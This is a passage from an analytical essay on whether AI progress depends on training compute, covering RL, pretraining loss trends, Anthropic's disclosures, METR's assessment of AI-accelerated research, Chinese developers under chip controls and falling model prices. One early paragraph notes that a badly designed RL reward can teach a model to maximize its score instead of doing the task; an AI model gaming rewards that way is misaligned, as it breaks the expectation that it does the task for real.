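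This complicates the case for claim (b). Training compute includes the RL in a model's final run, so it can change even when pretraining loss doesn't. Some of what looks like a better method is compute moved or added to a new stage. Progress hasn't slowed since. Anthropic's AECI rose 29.4 points in the 16 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, or about 22 points a year. It rose another 7.5 points in the three months to Claude Opus 5.5, or about 30 a year. Pretraining was also improving by then, so we can't tell from these figures whether RL alone would have kept up the pace.

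Anthropic expects further gains from RL. Kaplan warns that if companies agreed to cap pretraining, they would turn to smaller, cheaper base models with much heavier RL. That could be risky, because a model trained with RL learns whatever the grader rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, 机器之心 reports, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task as intended.

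### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI made the same shift in 2025, when it was short of chips. Each GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue that pattern. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article on the news site Transformer, gives two reasons why OpenAI used less, drawing largely on Epoch data analyst Josh You.

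One reason was a shortage of hardware. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You called this "pretty irresponsible". Even increasing the compute used for training runs a hundredfold every three years would require the company's total computing power to grow about fivefold a year, and doing so every two years would require it to grow tenfold a year.

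The other reason was that developers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of compute. A smaller base model also reduces the compute needed for RL, since each attempt uses less.

GPT-4.5 was especially disappointing at coding. Josh You believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, although GPT-4.5's general score on AECI is about 4 points higher. If he and the AECI scores are both right, what a developer did after pretraining mattered even more for code than the general scores suggest.

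GPT-5 scored 150 on the public ECI, higher than any earlier model, which supports claim (b). But OpenAI was partly forced into the smaller run, and both reasons for it could be temporary. New datacenters ease the compute shortage, and the RL gains that need the least compute come first.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pretraining then started to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied the 13 models for which OpenAI had published losses. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast (plausible range about 4 to 10 times). The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model from November with a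 loss of 0.732, which is lower than the 0.761 of OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

A loss can be converted into a perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty about what comes next. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.47, and a loss of 0.761 is about 2.14. The change looks small because it is averaged over every token, including the obvious ones. The scaling law that Ho and colleagues used implies that the loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows at a steady rate, so a faster fall means that something changed.

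The sevenfold figure depends a good deal on how slowly the loss fell in the earlier years. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year. The recent rate is about three times that average, which is still a striking change.

Anthropic's figures, which come from a different dataset, offer a partial check. Anthropic seems to have sped up too, but by much less than OpenAI. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The recent decline is roughly 2.4 times as fast, though this ratio may be too high because the recent period ends with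 an internal model and the earlier one with a released model.

According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, growth in ECI capability scores hasn't sped up as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. So a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress in coding.

### Why the loss fell

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to "long term research and compute investments", and to a smaller extent to automation. It doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute, which is the important question for claim (b).

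A calculation shows how much there is to explain. Suppose OpenAI's loss follows a curve like the one Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small modern Transformers, with their exponent of 0.093. If the lowest possible loss were zero, going from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take

(0.902 / 0.761)^(1/0.093) ≈ 6

times as much effective compute. But some code is unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss must be above zero. If it were 0.5, the ratio inside the brackets would be 0.402/0.261 and the answer about 100 times. OpenAI says it doesn't know where the floor is. The exponent comes from much smaller models and different text, so these figures are only illustrative. A 6-fold increase could easily have come from larger training runs alone. A 100-fold increase would almost certainly have needed better methods or data as well.

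A second possible explanation is a backlog of pretraining improvements. For about two years, developers could get cheaper gains from RL and had too few chips for much larger runs. They may have kept finding ways to improve pretraining, then applied many of them at once when they trained new base models. The long flat stretch in OpenAI's losses fits this well. A backlog is also compatible with OpenAI's own explanation, since several years of research can still produce its gains all at once. If there was a backlog, the rate of improvement since February overstates how much researchers can find in a year, and it will drop once the backlog is used up.

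In a reply on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov says he thinks both companies probably return to existing base models and train them for longer. Some of the points on the loss curves would then be later stages of one model, not new designs. Nesov also guesses that new pretraining methods arrived during 2026 and were worth about a 3-fold gain in effective compute. Neither company has confirmed this.

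Third, part of the acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measures loss. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern about the shape of the curve. thezvi doubts it but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and this affects the results because OpenAI reports loss per token. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.91 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96. The change may have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early years look flatter than they were. It can't explain a fall that began almost two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

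Kaplan lists other choices that can raise the loss without making the final model any worse, such as how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of training, or how well the format of the test data matches the training data. Changes like these could also lower the loss without making the model any better. And a model that has seen more of OpenAI's code will predict that code better without necessarily being better at programming.

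Microsoft supplied some evidence against that last worry. It tested its base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, well below GPT-4.5's 0.876. So OpenAI isn't the only company that can get losses this low on OpenAI's code. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, which makes this a weaker check than a result from Google would be. But together with the steeper fall at Anthropic, it makes a pure measurement error unlikely.

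The remaining explanation is that AI systems are now doing some of the research. OpenAI says this has played a small role so far but reports "meaningful design contributions" from AI to its most recent models. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance in Mythos Preview and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, according to a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic also said this was the evidence it was least able to support publicly, because the details were too sensitive. The article suggests that more training compute probably also contributed. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so the statement doesn't cover later developments.

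More data could settle much of this, and Cotra and Denain discuss what would help. For claim (b), the most useful figure would be the training compute for each base model on OpenAI's curve. The fall in loss would be strong evidence that better methods can replace scale if that compute stayed about the same in 2026, but weak evidence if it grew many times larger. Reporting loss per byte of text, as Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman has suggested, would remove the tokenizer problem. A backlog would be harder to detect from outside, since only the companies know when they made each discovery.

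### Frontier models below 1e26 FLOP

Anthropic has released part of that missing information about its own models. On the day of Kaplan's post, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish clarified in a later post, cited by backslashN, that the figure includes RL.

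Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, 1e26 FLOP would cost about $140 million to $280 million. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and wasn't a 1e26 FLOP model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under the same assumptions, $30 million buys between 1.1e25 and 2.1e25 FLOP, so Anthropic's training runs could have grown several-fold since then and still be under 1e26. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, and the new disclosure doesn't contradict that.

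The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 1e26 FLOP, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. In that case, the models below that threshold might be mid-sized ones that were the best available when they came out. Some may also have learned from the larger models, as Nesov guesses Claude Opus 4.8 did.

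Even so, the disclosure is some of the best evidence for claim (b), because it comes from the company that trained the models and covers models that set new records. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks progress could speed up further without much larger runs, as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic made the disclosure as part of an argument about regulation. Laws in California and New York use 1e26 FLOP to define frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 1e25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

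Kaplan goes further than McCandlish and says a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP on one run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. This is a prediction that claim (b) will keep holding, and it assumes that research keeps getting more productive. It doesn't support claim (c), that progress could continue with total compute held fixed. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because a developer needs it for experiments, synthetic data and RL however small its final runs become.

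## Does finding better methods itself take a datacenter?

A company with small training runs can still have a large computing budget. At the prices used earlier, a run of 1e26 FLOP costs $140 million to $280 million, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. Yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for at least 35 runs of 1e26 FLOP. If much of the money is spent finding the methods that keep training runs small, claim (b) could be true while claim (c), that progress can continue with total compute held fixed, is false.

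### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and now spends that much about every four days.

Neither company publishes a current breakdown. If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI seems to, with half serving customers and a twentieth going to final runs, it spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in the quarter and $500 million on final runs. The real split may differ, especially because RL has become a bigger part of final runs since 2024.

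One developer's compute could also keep growing after the world's supply stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If chip production had ended then, OpenAI could have kept tripling its compute each year for about two years by outbidding everyone else. Claim (c) is about what happens once a developer has no more chips to buy.

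### Trying an idea at several sizes

No developer can test every idea in a full-size run, so researchers test ideas in small runs and predict what would happen in a large one. At Anthropic, the Science of Scaling team, led by Ted Moskovitz, does this. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's work as reducing uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

Testing a method at one scale isn't enough, because its benefit can change with scale. Suppose a new method's compute efficiency gain over the old one grows as C^0.1, where C is training compute. If the gain is 0.9 at 1e20 FLOP, the new method is slightly worse there, but its gain rises to 1.4 at 1e22 and 3.6 at 1e26. A researcher who tested only at 1e20 would discard a very good idea. They could just as easily adopt a bad one, since a method with a gain of 1.3 at 1e20 that shrinks at the same rate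 is worse than the old one at 1e22 and needs three times as much compute at 1e26.

The cost of a test rises in proportion to its size. These figures use Denain and Wu's rental prices and 30% utilisation:

| Size of run | Cost of one run | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1e20 FLOP | $140 to $280 | 6 minutes |
| 1e22 FLOP | $14,000 to $28,000 | 9 hours |
| 1e24 FLOP | $1.4 million to $2.8 million | 39 days |
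| 1e26 FLOP | $140 million to $280 million | 11 years |

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 ideas at 1e20 FLOP, the best 100 of them at 1e22 and the best 10 at 1e24. This would cost $16 million to $31 million in total, about a ninth of the price of a final run at 1e26. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. Small-scale screening therefore can't account for most of that spending. Most of it must go on many more large tests than in this example, complete models that the company never releases, synthetic data and RL experiments. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could still run small tests of as many ideas as its staff could think of, but it would have to ration the large tests.

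### Methods found on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, which limits runs to eight H100s, shows how much people can improve training methods with very little compute. In May 2024 a run took 45 minutes, or 6 chip-hours, and cost $9 to $18. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. A run at that speed costs 30 to 60 cents.

The third of those records introduced Muon, a new optimizer. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, models thousands of times larger than the one in the contest. So at least one method that developers now use in very large runs came from experiments that cost a few dollars each.

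Most of the 31-fold speed-up came from changes less impressive than Muon. METR attributes about 21-fold of it to shallow or moderate changes, such as tuning settings or moving to a newer software library. One library change made training 30% faster. Changes like that often get more arithmetic out of the same chips without cutting the FLOP a model needs, and large developers probably made many of them long ago. The records also include only successes, so nobody can tell how many ideas failed before each one.

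Muon needed more work at scale. Moonshot had to add a correction to keep Kimi K2's training stable, and a run of a few minutes on a tiny model would probably not have revealed the instability. AI systems had also set four speedrun records by April 2026, but METR (2026) cautions that AI agents may solve many "toy" problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading developers use.

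### Methods that look useless in small runs

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the speedrun would miss the most valuable kind of method. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago surveyed published language models and sorted their improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help models of every size, while compute-dependent ones help only large models and do little for small ones, or even harm them.

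One of the compute-dependent examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers tested it mostly on small models in 2019, when memory wasn't a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew.

The team then tested some of the improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Josephson cites gains of 10- to 50-fold or more from compute-dependent improvements at large scale, and estimates that these improvements account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

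This finding hurts claim (c) less than it seems to, because nearly all of the compute-dependent improvements the survey found were the Transformer and its derivatives, and the Transformer's advantage was already visible in small runs. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP, which one H100 can do in about three seconds, so a researcher with one chip could have seen that it was better. Josephson's team also ran its experiments at a single model size, so the sorting of methods by whether they depend on compute relies partly on which ones appear in large published models.

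Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson agrees, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

That reply does not support endless growth in compute. An experiment that runs 300 H100s for a week performs about 5e22 FLOP and costs $76,000 to $151,000. Research spending of $4.5 billion a quarter would pay for roughly 30,000 such experiments. Finding and checking methods at this scale does take a datacenter, but the leading developers already have several and would keep them if they stopped buying chips. The harder question for claim (c) is whether research can keep its pace without more compute each year.

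### What sped up Anthropic's research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to passages of the assessment quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on AECI, its internal capability index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

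METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR reasons that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The speed-up also began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to company figures in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

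Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

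The public scores are also consistent with a smaller speed-up. Toby Ord points out that Anthropic trained Mythos in a much bigger run than its earlier models, which may have produced a one-time jump. After allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. If so, readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

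METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Rodriguez summarises this as ruling out more computing power, but METR's claim covers only the compute used to train each model. Compute used for research could have sped up progress without being counted as training compute.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and became convinced that the speed-up was real. But he argues that growth in research compute explains enough of the speed-up to bring AI's share below half.

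### What ten times the labour would buy

Tadepalli's model treats research as a product of two inputs:

pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the help researchers get from AI. With research compute fixed, ten times the labour multiplies the pace by 10^0.55, or about 3.5, while ten times the research compute with the same labour multiplies it by 10^0.45, or about 2.8.

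Suppose Anthropic's research compute grew 4-fold in a year, in line with its total spending. That alone would multiply the pace of progress by 4^0.45, or about 1.9, which is as large as the whole measured speed-up. AI would have to raise effective labour more than 3.1-fold in the same year to contribute more than compute did. Both changes together would multiply the pace by about 3.5. If both happened, something else must have slowed progress to the measured rate, most likely that good ideas were getting harder to find.

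METR's conclusion could still be right despite this calculation. Research compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth may have only kept the pace steady as ideas got harder to find. If compute then kept growing at the same rate, it can't explain why the pace doubled. The disagreement therefore depends on whether Anthropic's research compute started growing faster around the time of the speed-up, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures.

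The dispute over AI's share of the speed-up matters less for claim (c). Even if AI caused 80% of it, that happened at a company whose compute was growing fast. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, according to the report's summary in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But that forecast is for a company that expects many more chips, so it is weak evidence about a company that gets no more.

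#### How solid the exponents are

No experiment has measured the exponents 0.55 and 0.45. Budgets offer one way to estimate them, because under a formula like this a company gets the most from its money when it spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that it spent $5 billion on research and development compute. Those figures would put the labour exponent at only 0.12. Salaries leave out company shares, which are a large part of pay at OpenAI, so the true exponent must be higher.

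Guesses about how much AI assistance speeds up progress also imply exponents. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), guesses that overall progress would double once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which implies an exponent of 0.55, the same as Tadepalli's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up all staff 4-fold would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.40. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) discusses an estimate that gives compute a weight of about two-thirds and labour about one-third.

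| Basis | Labour exponent | Pace with 10 times the labour and fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's model | 0.55 | 3.5-fold |
| Kwa's guess for METR | 0.55 | 3.6-fold |
| Redwood Research's conversion | 0.40 | 2.5-fold |
| Estimate in Ho and Whitfill | 0.33 | 2.1-fold |
| OpenAI's 2024 salaries and compute | 0.12 | 1.3-fold |

Self-reports from staff are inconclusive. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. With an exponent of 0.55, a true 12-fold increase in labour would make progress almost 4 times as fast, about double what METR measured. The employees may be overestimating, or AI may be speeding up the parts of their work that weren't holding research back.

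Ho and Whitfill think the data is too weak for precise estimates. For example, counts of a company's own staff and chips miss ideas that come from universities and competitors. They propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. A large AI company could already run such an experiment, and it would test claim (c) much better than anything in the table.

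#### Reasons the gain could be smaller

The formula assumes that more labour can always make up for less compute. A more general version lets the two depend on each other:

pace = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this turns into the earlier formula. With ρ at −1 and both inputs starting at 1, ten times the labour only doubles the pace, and no amount of labour can raise it more than 2.2-fold. History is some evidence against a limit that tight, since the ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude without research stopping. But the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the best models, rather than compute in general. Those experiments have needed more compute as models have grown, so a company with far more chips may not be able to run many more of them. If final runs stopped growing along with the supply of chips, that particular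 constraint would ease.

AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer with a fixed supply that used half of its research compute to run them would have only half left for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, ten times the labour would then multiply the pace by 3.5 × 0.5^0.45, or about 2.6. Epoch AI adds that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results.

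A faster pace may not last, either. In the estimate that Ho and Whitfill discuss, counting compute as a bottleneck cuts the returns to research effort about threefold, to below 1. At that level, each improvement in AI researchers would lead to a smaller one, so progress on fixed hardware would gradually slow.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a more pessimistic result. They model the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, and derive that its growth must be proportional to growth in compute, so it would stop growing if compute did. But their model assumes that software progress can't sustain itself, and they fitted it to data from 2019 to 2025, when compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. Those data can't show whether time horizons would keep growing if compute stopped.

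### Chinese developers and the chip controls

US export controls, which have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, are the closest thing to a real test. Chinese developers didn't choose to have less compute, so they are a better comparison than companies that decided to spend less.

The best-known result is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that its final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls. Meta used about 30.84 million hours, 11 times as many, on full H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson credits DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. Lower precision gets more FLOP out of each chip, so some of the 11-fold difference comes from using the hardware more efficiently. Josephson also judges that DeepSeek's most important methods were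 compute-dependent. If so, a company short of chips still got methods to work that help mainly at scale, which is some support for claim (c). However, the reported chip-hours leave out the experiments that preceded the final run.

American AI companies have far more compute than Chinese ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's datacenter at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones.

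In Tadepalli's model, a company working alone with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's pace and fall nearly eight months further behind every year. A gap that stays at a few months looks more typical of a follower that gets many of its ideas from the leader.

Chinese developers can build on others' work by reading published research and distilling stronger models. That would help explain why final runs took a larger share of development compute at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI. Smaller companies may also spend less on experiments because a useful final run takes up more of a small budget.

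They have also had more compute than the controls suggest, because they could rent Nvidia chips in datacenters outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

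Moonshot's expectation is a forecast, and the company has an interest in the policy. A slower release schedule also doesn't necessarily mean slower research. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot expects to keep improving its models, but more slowly. In Tadepalli's model, a developer whose staff stayed the same would have to lose almost 80% of its research compute before its pace halved. How much of Moonshot's compute is overseas isn't public, so we can't yet tell whether the model fits.

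## Can small and cheap models keep up in coding?

Small models, like developers with little compute, can stay near the leaders partly by learning from them. On coding benchmarks, cheap models now often match expensive ones within months. This is good evidence for claim (a), that developers can match existing quality with less compute. It doesn't show whether cheap models could keep improving without expensive ones to learn from, or whether an equal score means equally good work on a long job.

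### What makes a model cheap to run

Generating one token takes roughly 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses, one to multiply and one to add. A model that uses 33 billion parameters needs about 6.6e14 FLOP for a 10,000-token answer, which an H100 running at peak speed could perform in less than a second. In practice, generating the answer takes longer because the chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory for every token.

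A mixture-of-experts model saves compute because each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs about an eighteenth of the compute per token of a dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in memory. This is a bigger problem on a home computer than in a datacenter, where many users share the same copy of the model.

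Two models that Alibaba released in April 2025 differ little in quality despite a large difference in compute. Qwen3-32B uses all of its roughly 33 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 31 billion and so needs about a tenth of the compute per token. In data collected by Epoch AI, they scored about 67% and 62% respectively on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science.

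In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) find that mixture-of-experts models offer the best value among the stronger open models, but dense models are still cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size. The mixture-of-experts models are also newer on average, so better data or training may explain part of their advantage.

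Storing a model's parameters at lower numerical precision saves memory. Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. A program can divide the parameters into small blocks, store a scale for each block, and round each parameter to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. If the levels are 0.1 apart, for example, a parameter of 0.33 becomes 0.3. With the scales included, each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes, so a 33-billion-parameter model shrinks from about 61 gibibytes (GiB) to about 17. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat, and coarser rounding reduces it more.

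Distillation makes a small model more capable. A stronger model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning and code for a large set of programming tasks. The developer can run the tests, keep the solutions that pass, and train the small model to predict the teacher's text token by token, as in pretraining. The small model can copy working solutions, whereas with RL alone it would first have to find them by trial and error.

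Distillation can be very cheap. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model. Training a student model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 6 × 3.2e10 × 4e9, or about 8e20 FLOP, which would cost $1,100 to $2,200 at Denain and Wu's prices. This excludes the cost of the teacher and of the student's pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens.

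### How far behind is a model on one graphics card?

Epoch AI estimated that, in August 2025, a gaming computer could run a model about as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate was based on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost under $2,500. The card can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with enough memory left for the software and an 8,000-token text.

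Epoch compared the best open-weight models of that size, which anyone can download, with the best models of any kind. The small models were about 7 months behind on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and o1 had scored 75% the previous December. The small models were about 6 months behind on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and about 12 months behind on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

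None of these measures tests coding specifically, and coding is harder to fit on one card. The memory needed for the text grows with its length, from about 6.6 GiB at 8,000 tokens to about 15 GiB at 20,000, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. A coding agent reading through a large project can easily go past 20,000 tokens.

More recent comparisons cover open models of any size. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) measures how long open models took to match scores that closed models had reached first on 17 benchmarks. The lag is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't download and train on. Both lags have grown since January 2025,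 when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

A model that fits on one card can't be better than the best open model of any size, so on private tests it probably lags by at least 8 to 10 months. A one-year lag is also a larger gap in scores than it used to be. A gap of 8 points in four months works out to about 24 points a year, while only 20 points separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

Few comparable coding scores are available for small open models in late 2026, so it is uncertain how far they currently lag in coding. The most impressive open coding results come from large models. For example, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reported that Moonshot's flagship Kimi K3 led a ranking of models on building web pages after its first day of testing.

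There is some sign that small models are useful for coding. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses Qwen3.6 27B, which is about the right size for a gaming graphics card. The smaller model needs close supervision, which helps the commenter keep understanding the code, and it still handles a lot of the boring work. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a model well behind the frontier can still be good enough for a job.

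### How fast is the price falling?

Most people who use a cheap model rent it from a company instead of running it at home, so its price matters more to them than its size. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

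The price of achieving a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, but not coding.

*The Price of Progress* does include a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects. Its authors collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used, and fitted this formula:

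log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Here β₂ is the rate at which the price of a given level of performance changes. The fit uses only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. Counting all the tokens matters because a reasoning model may have a low price per token but use many tokens. An older estimate from Epoch AI, based on the price per token, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

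The best-known estimates of falling AI prices provide little evidence about coding. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given level of performance fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is 4.7-fold, but it uses only 13 data points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price increase.

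They also try to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone can rent out an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to what it costs to run. Open-weight prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves about 3.2-fold from better methods, such as distillation and mixture of experts. The figure for the mathematics problems is nearly the same. The rest of the overall decline, about 1.15-fold on GPQA Diamond, would come from shrinking profit margins at the companies with closed models.

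That 3-fold figure depends on which models are included. It covers only the open-weight models that offered a new best deal. Across all the open-weight models, the price for a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the improvement from hardware alone. The authors plausibly attribute this to many developers aiming for something else, such as speed. The 3-fold figure therefore describes the best available deals rather than the typical model.

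The 3-fold figure is much more relevant than the 13-fold one to claim (c), that progress can continue with total compute held fixed. A company that stopped buying chips would still benefit from better methods, but it wouldn't get the savings from newer hardware, and cutting profit margins doesn't free up any compute.

### Cheap models that match expensive ones

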